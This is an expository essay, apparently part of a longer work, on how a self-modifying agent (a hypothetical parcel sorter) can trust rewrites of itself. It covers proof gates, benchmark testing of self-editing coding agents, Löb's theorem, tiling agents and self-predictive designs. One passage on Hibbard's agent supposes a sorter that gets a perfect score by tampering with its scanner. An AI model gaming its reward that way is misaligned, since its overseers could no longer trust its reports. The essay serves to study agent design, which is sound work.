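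The axioms fail to prove infinitely many improvements. Take a program q that outputs 1. Replacing a program p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. Suppose the axioms could prove all but finitely many improvements. A programmer could then write a program that searches all possible proofs and lists every improvement it finds, and could add the missing ones by hand. To find out whether any program p ever outputs 1, the programmer could run p while watching the list for the replacement of p with q. Eventually, either p would output 1 or the replacement would appear. But no program can settle this question for every p, any more than it can solve the halting problem, so the supposition is false.

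This limitation is less serious for a working agent than it sounds. If the old program stops with the wrong output and the new one stops with the right output, anyone can prove the improvement by running both. With reasonable axioms, the gate therefore misses only improvements over old programs that run forever. The sorter's present label reader always answers within eight seconds, so this exception does not apply to it.

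Moser and colleagues' score covers only a single input. If the sorter wants a reader that gives the right answer for every possible label, and labels can be any length, running the new reader can never confirm that it does. Some readers would be right every time even though no proof of it exists.

### Trying every candidate under a time limit

The theorems no longer apply if the gate judges programs by what they do within a fixed time. Moser and colleagues define a *bounded score*, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals to B and the time for generating each one to T_E steps. They prove (Theorem 3) that a searcher can then be sound and also find an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, provided the generator produces all B proposals within the time limit.

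The method is simply to try everything. The searcher runs the old program for up to T steps and notes its bounded score. It gives the generator up to T_E steps to produce the first proposal, runs that proposal for up to T steps, and returns it if its score is higher. Otherwise it goes on to the next. If we count only the steps it simulates, the whole search takes at most

T + B(T_E + T)

steps. With a limit of a million steps for each program, 100,000 steps for generating each proposal and a list of 1,000 proposals, this comes to

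1,000,000 + 1,000 × 1,100,000 = 1,101,000,000,

or about 1.1 billion steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would finish in little more than a second, although simulation adds some overhead.

The self-referring program, q, now runs out of time. It has to run the searcher to determine whether the searcher will return it. That may take 1.1 billion steps, and q is limited to a million. When its time is up, q has output nothing, so its bounded score is 0 and the searcher correctly rejects it. No shortcut would help, because it would lead to the same contradiction as in Lloyd's proof. If q were first on the list and could predict the searcher's choice in time, it would make the prediction wrong.

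The limits can differ between proposals. The gate can set them using any calculation that is sure to finish, such as one that gives longer programs more time, as long as it does so before running the test. Moser and colleagues have published a version of Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs mechanically.

All this depends on replacing the true score with a bounded one, which limits the number of steps a program can run. A program that would output the right answer one step after the limit gets 0. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of accepted updates can raise the bounded score while the true score falls.

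The search time also rises quickly as the list gets longer. If the searcher tries every program that fits in 30 bits, B is about a billion, and the search takes nearly 14 days with the same time limits. With 40 bits, it takes 38 years. Long lists of test cases also add time. If the sorter tests 1,000 candidate readers on all 10,000 stored labels and allows two seconds for each label, it may need 20 million seconds, or 231 days. If it runs the tests only in its spare two seconds per parcel, they would take more than three years.

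Testing an agent that interacts with its surroundings may take even more computation, because what it sees next depends on what it has done. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to this case if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, a fixed number of steps, and a time limit for each step, and if the environment's probabilities are known exactly. The gate would have to run a policy on 1,023 different histories to compute its expected reward over ten parcels, with two possible percepts after each. For 30 parcels, it would need about a billion runs. At a million steps per run, testing each candidate would take 12 days.

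### Running the new program on a sample

Most designers settle for testing a sample. Suppose the sorter runs the new reader on n labels, chosen at random from the kind it will handle, and finds no errors. It can then be 95% confident that the reader's error rate is below about 3/n, because a reader with a higher rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95% of such trials. After 100 labels, the limit is 3%, so the new reader might still send about 260 of the sorter's 8,640 daily parcels to the wrong belt. After 10,000 labels, the limit is 0.03%, or two or three parcels a day. Lowering the limit by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many tests.

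This guarantee holds only if the sample is representative of the labels to be read later. If the sorter stored its labels in summer and rain smudges them in autumn, the 0.03% figure does not apply. A reader tuned to the stored labels could also pass the trial and do badly on new ones.

An agent can avoid setting time aside for a separate trial by testing the modification in use. Schmidhuber's earlier systems did this with the success-story algorithm. At intervals, the algorithm reviews the modifications made so far and undoes those that have not led to faster gains in reward. However, a bad modification stays in effect until the next review.

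*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that relies on benchmark trials. It keeps an archive of coding agents that use a language model to write software. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent edits its own code to produce a child. The system then runs the child on programming tests and either adds it to the archive or discards it. Because the archive holds more than the current best agent, the search can return to an older agent and try different changes. On SWE-bench, the agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

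Despite its name, the system differs from Schmidhuber's machine in that it accepts a child without proof that the child is better. It also cannot change its own search, because the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) as later systems that can also edit the procedure for making modifications.

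Testing uses much of the computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine immediately tests each new agent on several tasks, so it may keep testing one that has just failed nine in a row while a more promising older agent goes untested. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) let their system choose after each test whether to test again or create a new agent. They report a higher score on SWE-bench Verified with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours.

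Small samples also make the scores uncertain. Robeyns and colleagues tested their self-editing agent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. An agent that solves half of all such problems would typically score between 43% and 57% on a random 50 of them, so an apparent modest improvement could easily be luck. Halving this spread takes four times as many problems.

Adding more problems would not help if the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and the audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. A gate that relies on such tests may reject a real improvement because the tests count some correct solutions as failures.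 Training on the benchmark's problems could raise an agent's score both before and after a modification, so it does not by itself explain a rise from 20% to 50%. But it makes both scores a poor guide to how the agent would do on software that its language model was not trained on.

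## Trusting a successor by proof when its actions cannot be predicted

Testing on a sample suits a label reader, which has one narrow task and gives answers that a scanner can check. The sorter has no such sample for testing a new gate that can find proofs the old one would miss, because the new gate will approve planners, arm controllers and further gates that nobody has written yet.

To predict the new gate's decisions, the sorter would have to find, for every proposal that might ever arrive, the proof that the new gate would find, or establish that the new gate would find none. A sorter that could do the new gate's entire job in this way would not need a better gate. Running the new gate's code ahead of time would save no computation, and Lloyd's theorem rules out a shortcut that always works.

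People often trust machines they cannot predict. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, since doing so would have let them play as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would choose moves that helped it win.

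*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor, or any other thinking system, whose exact actions the reasoner cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people cannot foresee what minds much cleverer than their own would do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

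In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) turned the idea into a requirement, the *Vingean principle*. As Demski restates it, a theorem about trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do, so the trust has to come from more abstract facts about the successor. The sorter may argue that whatever the new gate approves will be safe, but not that the new gate will approve controller 7 and that controller 7 is safe.

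### The rule that blocks its own successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that does something only after proving that doing it achieves a goal. Let G be that goal, for example "The sorter's arm never swings past its guard rail." Let T be the *theory* in which the agent writes its proofs, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The notation □φ means "T proves φ". The agent may perform an act b only if □(b → G), where b → G means "if the agent does b, then G holds".

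Now let the act be to install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but finds proofs faster. The agent has to prove that installing it achieves G. The natural argument has three steps:

1. Before the successor does any act b, it will have proved b → G in T.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So b → G is true of every act the successor does, and G holds.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, without knowing which acts the successor will choose, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. But the agent cannot prove step 2 in T, as the argument requires, even though an agent that acts on T's theorems already treats them as true.

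The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove □φ → φ, then T can prove φ. In other words, T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for claims that it can prove anyway. (T must include a modest amount of arithmetic, so that it can describe its own proofs.)

To approve its successor by the three-step argument, the agent would need T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every act b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove b → G for every act, including "swing the arm past the rail", so the agent's rule would let it do anything. If T is trustworthy, it cannot prove the formula for every b, and the agent cannot install a successor exactly as careful as itself, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

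When φ is "1 = 2", the statement □φ → φ amounts to "T does not prove that 1 = 2", which means that T is consistent. In this case, Löb's theorem implies that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 1 = 2, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof needs three facts about T. First, if T proves a claim, T also proves that it does, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Second, T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ. Third, T proves the first fact, written as □φ → □□φ.

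It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Just as a program can print its own text, a sentence ψ can be equivalent in T to "If T proves this sentence, then φ", or in symbols

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent. So □ψ gives □(□ψ → φ).
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ. So □ψ gives □□ψ.
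3. Putting these together, □ψ gives □φ.
4. By assumption □φ gives φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
6. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

The argument does not depend on the content of φ, so it applies equally to a theorem of arithmetic, a safety claim about a robot arm and a falsehood. If a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for every φ, it therefore also proves falsehoods and cannot be trusted.

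### A fixed number of rewrites

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom for each claim φ, stating that φ is true if T₀ proves it. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can carry out step 2 of the argument for a successor that uses T₄, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₃. After five rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. In general, an agent that starts with Tₙ can approve n rewrites in a row.

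A designer can easily make n very large, because the axioms of level one billion take little more space to write down than those of level five. An agent that rewrote itself every second would take nearly 32 years to use up a billion levels. The lost axioms would also make little difference to a sorter's daily work, because few facts about robot arms depend on them.

Even so, the arrangement makes little sense as a standard of trust. An agent at level three must reject a successor that its level-four predecessor would have accepted, although nothing about the successor has changed. The agent also knows from the start that it will eventually reject every successor that reasons as it does, however good.

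Starting at an infinite level does not stop the levels from running out. A theory that contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other numbered levels can justify trust in any one of them. But the agent has to pick a particular numbered level for its first successor, and each later successor must have a lower level than the one before.

The agent in this argument is a *satisficer*, which accepts any act it can prove achieves the goal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* contrasts this with a *meliorizer*, which starts with a fallback policy and looks for improvements, and a *maximizer*, which finds the best strategy. The commenter considers the maximizer untenable. The Gödel machine resembles a meliorizer because it compares a rewrite with carrying on as before. It may run into the same obstacle, because the value of switching to a successor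 that rewrites itself by proof depends on whether that successor's proofs can be relied on.

### Leaving the level unspecified

Benja Fallenstein proposed a single theory that does not specify its own level. The proposal, *parametric polymorphism*, takes its name from a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. The theory, T_κ, consists of arithmetic with an extra symbol κ that stands for some whole number. For each claim φ about a number, it has the axiom

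if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Let φ(κ) be the statement "The arm stays inside its rail for the next κ steps", and suppose the agent acts only when it can prove φ(κ). Its successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The axiom lets the agent conclude that the arm will be safe under the successor for κ − 1 steps, though not for κ. If the agent can also prove that its own next step is safe, it has shown that the arm is safe for κ steps, as its rule requires. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. The successor can approve a further successor in the same way, and no version uses a weaker theory than the one before.

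These axioms do not lead to false conclusions. If κ is 0, they are all true because their condition fails. If they are true for some value of κ, then everything T_κ proves holds for that value, which is what the axioms require when κ is one higher. So they are true for every whole number κ. Someone who follows this argument from outside can conclude that the arm will stay inside its rail for any number of steps they choose.

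The agent itself can never prove in T_κ that κ is greater than 0, let alone greater than 1,000, because the axioms also hold when κ is 0. As the commenter in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, and it can always build another agent like itself. So κ is not a hidden countdown, and no successor has to stop because it finds out that κ was too small.

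The sorter gives up the ability to rely on its successors for anything that takes time. Suppose the sorter needs a new camera part that arrives in three days, and a later version will have to install it. The sorter can't use its trust in that version to prove that the plan works, because it can't prove that κ is at least three days' worth of steps.

### An endless chain of trust and the procrastination paradox

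Marcello Herreshoff found a way to continue the chain without this restriction. His construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Most mathematicians believe ZFC is consistent, but if it is, it cannot prove its own consistency. The construction lists all ZFC proofs in order and defines each theory Tₙ as arithmetic plus one axiom: if none of the first n proofs on the list ends in a contradiction, then everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

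An agent that uses Tₙ can check that none of the first n proofs ends in a contradiction. It can then trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which only has to check one more proof before it trusts a successor that uses Tₙ₊₂. The level goes up by one with each rewrite, so the agents never run out of levels.

If ZFC is consistent, then so is T₀, even though T₀ looks dangerously close to a theory that asserts its own consistency. Suppose T₀ contained a contradiction. ZFC could prove that it did. ZFC can also prove that if ZFC itself had a contradiction, at place K on the list, then the axioms from T_K onwards would be true because their condition fails, and, working backwards, so would the axioms of all the earlier theories. T₀ would then be consistent. So from the contradiction in T₀, ZFC could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

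However, a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. In fact, each Tₙ proves that ZFC contains a contradiction. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound (proves only truths), then all of the theories have only *nonstandard models*. The axioms of each theory cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of larger structures with additional "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones.

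How much this matters depends on the goal. If the arm swings past the rail, it does so at some particular step, and in a model where the sorter can calculate each step, T₀ can prove that it happens. T₀ would then be inconsistent if it also proved that the arm never passes the rail. Since T₀ is consistent, any safety claim of this kind that it proves is true. Consistency doesn't guarantee the same for a claim that something will eventually happen, because no finite wait can show such a claim to be false.

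Suppose that the sorter's camera lens needs wiping once, on any day. Each day's version of the sorter can wipe the lens or leave it to the next version. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will act only if it has proved that some version will wipe the lens, and that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true. It concludes that the lens will get wiped even if it does nothing itself. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever wipes the lens. In this *procrastination paradox*, each version correctly derives a false conclusion from its axioms.

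The flaw is that the chain of reliance has no last member, so each agent can leave the lens to the next. A countdown of levels gives the chain a last member, which has to wipe the lens itself. A deadline also prevents endless deferral, and discounting can create one. If a clean lens loses a tenth of its value each day and the sorter must secure at least half the original value, someone has to wipe the lens within six days, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. An agent that uses T_κ would have to prove that someone wipes the lens within κ days. Since κ might be 0, the agent has to wipe the lens itself today.

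Even if no real agent has infinitely many successors, a theory like Herreshoff's could still let every version before the last pass the job on, and the last might not know that it is the last. The safest conclusion is that an endless chain of trust can support goals about what must never happen, but not open-ended goals about what must eventually happen.

### What a proof of trust costs

So far the successor could use proofs of any length. A real successor has a limit, such as a million characters per proof, so trusting it requires a much weaker assumption. If □ₙφ means "T proves φ in at most n characters", the agent needs only □ₙφ → φ for its successor's limit n.

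T can prove this for any particular n. If φ has a proof of at most n characters, T can use that proof. If not, T can go through every string of up to n characters and verify that none is a proof of φ. But with an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

In 1986, the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that much shorter proofs exist for a closely related statement, "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n characters". The length of his proofs grows only as a power of n. In 1987 he reduced it to at most a constant times n for theories with finitely many axioms. Each proof defines, within T, what it means for a sentence of limited length to be true, and then shows that every line of a proof with at most n characters must be true. Since a contradiction is not true, it can't be the last line, and this rules out a contradiction without going through all the strings.

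Pudlák's result also gives the agent its trust step, □ₙφ → φ, which means that if T has an n-character proof of φ, then φ is true. Adding "φ is false" to the axioms of T gives a larger theory. If T could prove φ in n characters, the larger theory would have a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than n characters. By Pudlák's result, the larger theory can prove, in a length proportional to n, that it has no such proof. So T can prove that if φ is false, then T has no n-character proof of φ, which is equivalent to □ₙφ → φ.

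Pudlák also showed that the proofs cannot be much shorter than this. His 1987 lower bound is proportional to n/(log n)². The argument uses the sentence "T has no proof of this sentence with at most n characters." If T is consistent, the sentence is true and every proof of it has more than n characters. The sentence also has a fairly short derivation in T from the statement that T has no contradiction below a somewhat larger length. A very short proof of that statement would therefore give a proof of the sentence with fewer than n characters, which is impossible.

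The countdown can return in another form when an agent has a fixed proof budget. All the versions use the same axioms, but each has a smaller budget than the last. Suppose that trusting a successor takes ten characters of proof for every character in the successor's budget. (The real constant depends on the theory and on how the agent writes its proofs.) An agent with a budget of a billion characters can then approve a successor with a budget of 100 million, which can approve one with a budget of 10 million. After six rewrites, the budget is 1,000 characters, which is too small to prove much about a robot arm.

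A separate, larger budget for approving successors would not remove the problem. If the sorter needs only 10,000 characters to justify an ordinary act, then at the same ratio it needs 100,000 to trust a successor's ordinary acts. The successor's own approvals may also run to 100,000 characters, so the sorter needs a million to trust those as well, and each further generation multiplies the length by ten.

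These figures describe one method, and Pudlák's bounds leave open whether a better one exists. If the constant in the lower bound were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, an agent would need at least 1.1 million characters to trust proofs of up to a billion characters. That is far below a billion, so the bounds do not rule out an agent that approves a successor whose budget equals or exceeds its own.

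### One proof for every budget

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. It largely rules out writing one proof that covers every budget, which would be better because the computation required would not rise with the limit. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), applies the theorem to systems with limited computational resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

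Let φ(k) be a claim about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs that rises with k. Suppose that T has a single proof that, for every k above some threshold,

□_{f(k)} φ(k) → φ(k).

Then T also proves φ(k) itself for every k above some threshold, which may be higher than the first. The limit f(k) must grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, because writing k down takes about log k characters. The limit must also allow for longer proofs, because Löb's argument requires T to prove that it has a proof, which takes more characters than the original proof.

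For example, let φ(k) be "A sorter whose gate accepts proofs of up to k characters never swings its arm past the rail." Suppose T had one proof that, for all large k, φ(k) is true whenever T proves it in k characters. T would then prove that all such sorters with large enough k are safe. A trustworthy T cannot prove this if the gate is badly designed, so it cannot have the first proof either. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause the strange consequences of Löb's theorem. He suspects that these consequences may also appear in reasoning systems other than formal logic.

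Critch's theorem is compatible with Pudlák's. Pudlák provides a separate trust proof for each limit, with longer proofs for higher limits, while Critch considers a single proof for all limits. To apply that single proof to a particular k, the agent would only need to write in the digits of k, so for large k the proof would be far shorter than Pudlák's lower bound allows for a claim that T cannot prove.

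The same theorem has a more welcome use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose both players submit the same program, which can read the other player's code. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Let φ(k) be the statement "Two copies of this program cooperate." If φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes φ(k) true. So the condition of Critch's theorem holds for every k, and the programs cooperate once k is large enough.

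Unlike the programs that Cooper and colleagues studied, these two programs do not run each other. They also do not need to be identical. Critch contrasts this with earlier designs by Tennenholtz (2004) and Fortnow (2009), which cooperate only after checking that the programs are equal, so a trivial difference in the code can prevent cooperation. An agent that rewrites itself would fail such a check against its own earlier versions.

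Löb's theorem helps here because a proof of cooperation causes the programs to cooperate. But a proof that the arm is safe does not make the arm safe, so a sorter that used the same reasoning could prove itself safe and still hit someone.

### What a fixed budget leaves open

Both results are about how long a proof must be, not how long it takes to find. The sorter may be able to use a trust proof of ten million characters if a designer writes it by following Pudlák's method. If the sorter has to search for the proof itself, it faces the same delays as the Gödel machine. Critch's theorem also guarantees only that a threshold exists. The threshold may be too high for the theorem to imply anything about an agent with a particular resource limit.

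A successor with stronger axioms is harder to trust by proof. Pudlák's short proofs are for a theory that reasons about itself. He conjectured that for every theory T there is a stronger theory S for which T's proofs that no proof in S of up to n characters reaches a contradiction grow faster than any power of n. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. If Pudlák is right, an agent may find it practical to trust a successor that reasons as it does, but not one that has adopted certain stronger axioms.

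A designer can avoid the obstacle by never letting the agent replace its proof checker. In Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, every modification a program makes to itself must come with a proof. Amin argues that progress in verification and large language models makes this worth trying, and that it would let people prove properties of systems that rewrite themselves. If the checker stays fixed, the sorter can ask for a proof that a new arm controller keeps the arm inside the rail. Löb's theorem does not prevent such a proof, because the claim is about motors and angles rather than about what T can prove.

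The sorter could then replace its label reader, its planner and even the program that searches for proofs, since the checker would catch a faulty proof whatever program produced it. Most of the gain from a better gate comes from finding proofs faster, so the sorter would lose little by keeping the checker. The designers still have to trust the checker and its axioms on grounds other than a proof in T. If they choose a wrong axiom about the motors, every later version of the sorter will inherit it, and the checker will reject any rewrite meant to correct it.

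## Estimating the worth of modifications that have not been made

A fixed checker lets the sorter adopt any rewrite that comes with a proof, but many promising rewrites have none. Nobody can prove that a planner trained on last month's parcels will do better next month, and the sorter can't test it on parcels that haven't arrived. The sorter could instead use its record of what it did, when it changed its program and how many parcels reached the right belt afterwards to estimate what a further change would be worth. Such an estimate may take far less computation than a proof or a full simulation, but it is useful only if later changes resemble earlier ones.

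### Predicting from the values already achieved

A planning agent estimates the value of an action by looking ahead, usually assuming that it will keep choosing by the same method. Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, points out that an agent with limited resources cannot evaluate an increase in its computing power this way. It would have to use its current processor to work out what it would decide with a faster one, and its environment would keep changing while it did so.

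Hibbard's *self-modelling agent* looks back instead. For each act in its history, it calculates how well things have gone since. If uⱼ is the utility at step j, γ is the discount factor and t is the present step, the achieved value of the act at step i is

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

The division scales up the sum to account for steps that have not happened yet. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the last three parcels went right, wrong and right. The achieved value since the first parcel is (1 + 0 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.729), or about 6.7 out of a possible 10. The achieved value since the third is 1/0.1 = 10. The newest values are the least reliable, since this 10 is based on a single success. The agent recalculates all the values as more parcels come in.

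The agent adds these values to its history as if they were further observations. It looks for a program that accounts for the extended history, giving more weight to shorter programs. This program predicts achieved values as well as percepts. The agent does not plan beyond its next act, so it uses the program to predict the value that would follow each available act and takes the one with the highest average predicted value.

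The agent therefore needs no assumption about its future form, because the values achieved after its past actions already reflect whatever it became. If the sorter did better each time it switched to a faster reader, the model can predict a similar gain from the next switch. Hibbard compares this with chess, where a programmer can estimate an improved program's strength before building it, because playing strength rises fairly regularly with the number of moves a program looks ahead.

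Choosing an act this way takes little computation. With 32 actions and 101 possible values, the sorter needs 3,232 probabilities, whereas a full look-ahead over ten parcels has 64¹⁰ paths. Finding the model takes far more computation. Hibbard notes that the computation needed to find the best model grows exponentially with the length of the history, and the self-modelling agent has to search for its model in the same way, with extra values to explain. His design removes the look-ahead but not this search, so a real agent would have to approximate the model. He offers no experiment to show how well an approximation would work.

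The design also risks circularity. Hibbard wants designers to define utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, because an agent that values its raw percepts may deceive itself. For example, a sorter that valued "right belt" reports could get a perfect score by tampering with the scanner. But if utility depends on the model, so do the achieved values, and the model is itself fitted to those values. Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility with a model from an earlier time step. At parcel 500, the sorter could score its history with its model from parcel 499, then fit a new model to those scores. This removes the circularity, but any mistake in the old model passes into the scores used to fit the new one. Hibbard accepts that an approximate utility function might lead to behaviour that the designers did not intend.

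A related design, AIQI, does have a proof of good performance. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes this agent, which also predicts its own future rewards and picks the act with the highest prediction. It adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and waits until they have all arrived, instead of scaling up an unfinished sum. With a limit of 100 parcels, the sorter would have to wait nearly 17 minutes to learn how an act turned out. AIQI also takes a random act now and then, so it keeps collecting evidence about acts it would otherwise avoid.

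Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that the predictors the agent considers include a correct one. This *grain of truth* condition is hard to meet because the correct predictor depends on how the agent behaves, which in turn depends on the predictors it considers. Kim and Lee can satisfy it with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. No ordinary program can do everything such an oracle does, so the proof does not establish how much computation a working version would need.

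### Predicting one's own next act instead of planning it

An agent can also keep the look-ahead and make it easier to compute. AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter, is the standard example of an agent that plans without regard to how much computation it uses. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that are simpler and fit its history better, and searches through all possible futures for the best plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces much of this planning with learning. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, has a weighted mixture of environments and another of policies, which serves as a model of itself. Each time it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the act.

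Self-AIXI values an act by calculating how much reward it would get if it took that act now and afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. It then takes the act with the highest value, so it optimizes only the present step.

If the sorter only chooses between its two belts and never modifies itself, a look-ahead over ten parcels has 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million. A planner has to find the best act at every branching point before it can value the branch above. Self-AIXI only needs an average over the acts it is likely to take. Computing that average exactly over every path would take about as long as planning, but a sample gives a good estimate. If values lie between 0 and 1, an average of 400 simulated futures has a standard error of at most 0.025, however many paths there are. A planner can't use random samples this directly, because averaging futures with randomly chosen acts estimates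 the value of acting randomly rather than the value of the best acts.

The self-model improves with use. At each step, Self-AIXI chooses an act that it estimates is at least as good as the one the self-model predicted. The self-model learns from this act, so it then predicts slightly better behaviour, which the agent can improve on again. The agent gradually stores the results of its choices instead of planning afresh after every percept.

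Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's as its history grows, provided that the environments the agent considers include the true one and the policies it considers include its own. The requirement on policies is another grain of truth condition, and they left open which sets of policies meet it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) both use reflective oracles to answer this question.

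The proof also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that it would not do much worse after an act it avoids than after the acts it takes. This assumption can fail. Suppose the sorter can put a parcel with a smudged label on a belt at once, with a 60% chance of being right, or set it aside. After setting it aside, it can turn the parcel over and read a second label, with a 90% chance of being right, or leave it there, which is worth nothing. The self-model gives a 50% chance that the sorter would turn it over. Setting the parcel aside is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the sorter puts the parcel on a belt.

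If the sorter ever did set a parcel aside, it would then turn the parcel over, since 0.9 is better than nothing. But it never sets one aside, so the self-model never learns this. The self-model's forecast is wrong only about a situation that the sorter avoids because of that forecast. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in exotic cases, but they haven't proved it. Kim and Lee consider the assumption unjustified, and show that Self-AIXI can do without it if the agent sometimes acts at random. In the example, a single random decision to set a parcel aside could be enough to start correcting the self-model.

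Exact Self-AIXI is not computable, so Catt and colleagues tested an approximation in five small games, with 10,000 steps in each. Two agents each simulated 500 futures before every action. One chose its later actions in those simulations at random, and the other predicted them with a learned self-model. The agent with the self-model did better in three games. In a maze, its average reward towards the end was 1.08 per step, compared with −1.0 for the other agent. The other two games showed no significant difference. Both agents also acted at random with a probability that began at 20% and then fell, so the experiment did not test what happens without exploration. There was only one run per game, and the agents had equal numbers of simulations rather than equal running time. Predicting an action with a learned model takes longer than picking one at random, so the self-model may save less computation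 than the results suggest.

Self-AIXI is also limited as a model of an agent that rewrites itself because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, it keeps its self-model separate from its model of the environment and does not consider itself part of that environment. The convergence proof applies to an agent that keeps choosing by the same rule, so it would no longer cover the sorter if the sorter replaced that rule with a faster one. Hibbard's agent has a single model of itself and its environment, which can represent such a change, but Hibbard does not prove that the model will learn to predict it correctly.

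### Prices for claims about programs

Some questions about a rewrite can be answered by computation alone. For example, the sorter has the new planner's code and lacks only the computation to find out whether the planner exceeds its time limit on any label of up to 100 characters. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. Whichever answer is true follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the sorter would have to be as sure of that answer as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

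*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for assigning probabilities to claims before the computation that would settle them is done. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow theorem prover releases some new theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the market's prices. A trader is a program that computes its orders in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

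Suppose the sorter receives a new planner every day, and each one keeps to its time limit, but proving that it does takes months. If the market kept pricing these claims at 70 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy a share in another claim. The trader would never risk more than 70 cents at a time and would make 30 cents on each proof, so its profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor does not allow this, so its prices for such claims must approach $1, long before the individual proofs arrive.

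*Logical Induction* explains that the market avoids the classic paradoxes of self-reference because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider the claim "Today's price for this claim is below 50 cents." If the price is 49 cents, the claim is true and a share is worth $1, but at 50 cents the claim is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought at 49 cents and sold at 50 would profit at either price. Because its orders must change continuously, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

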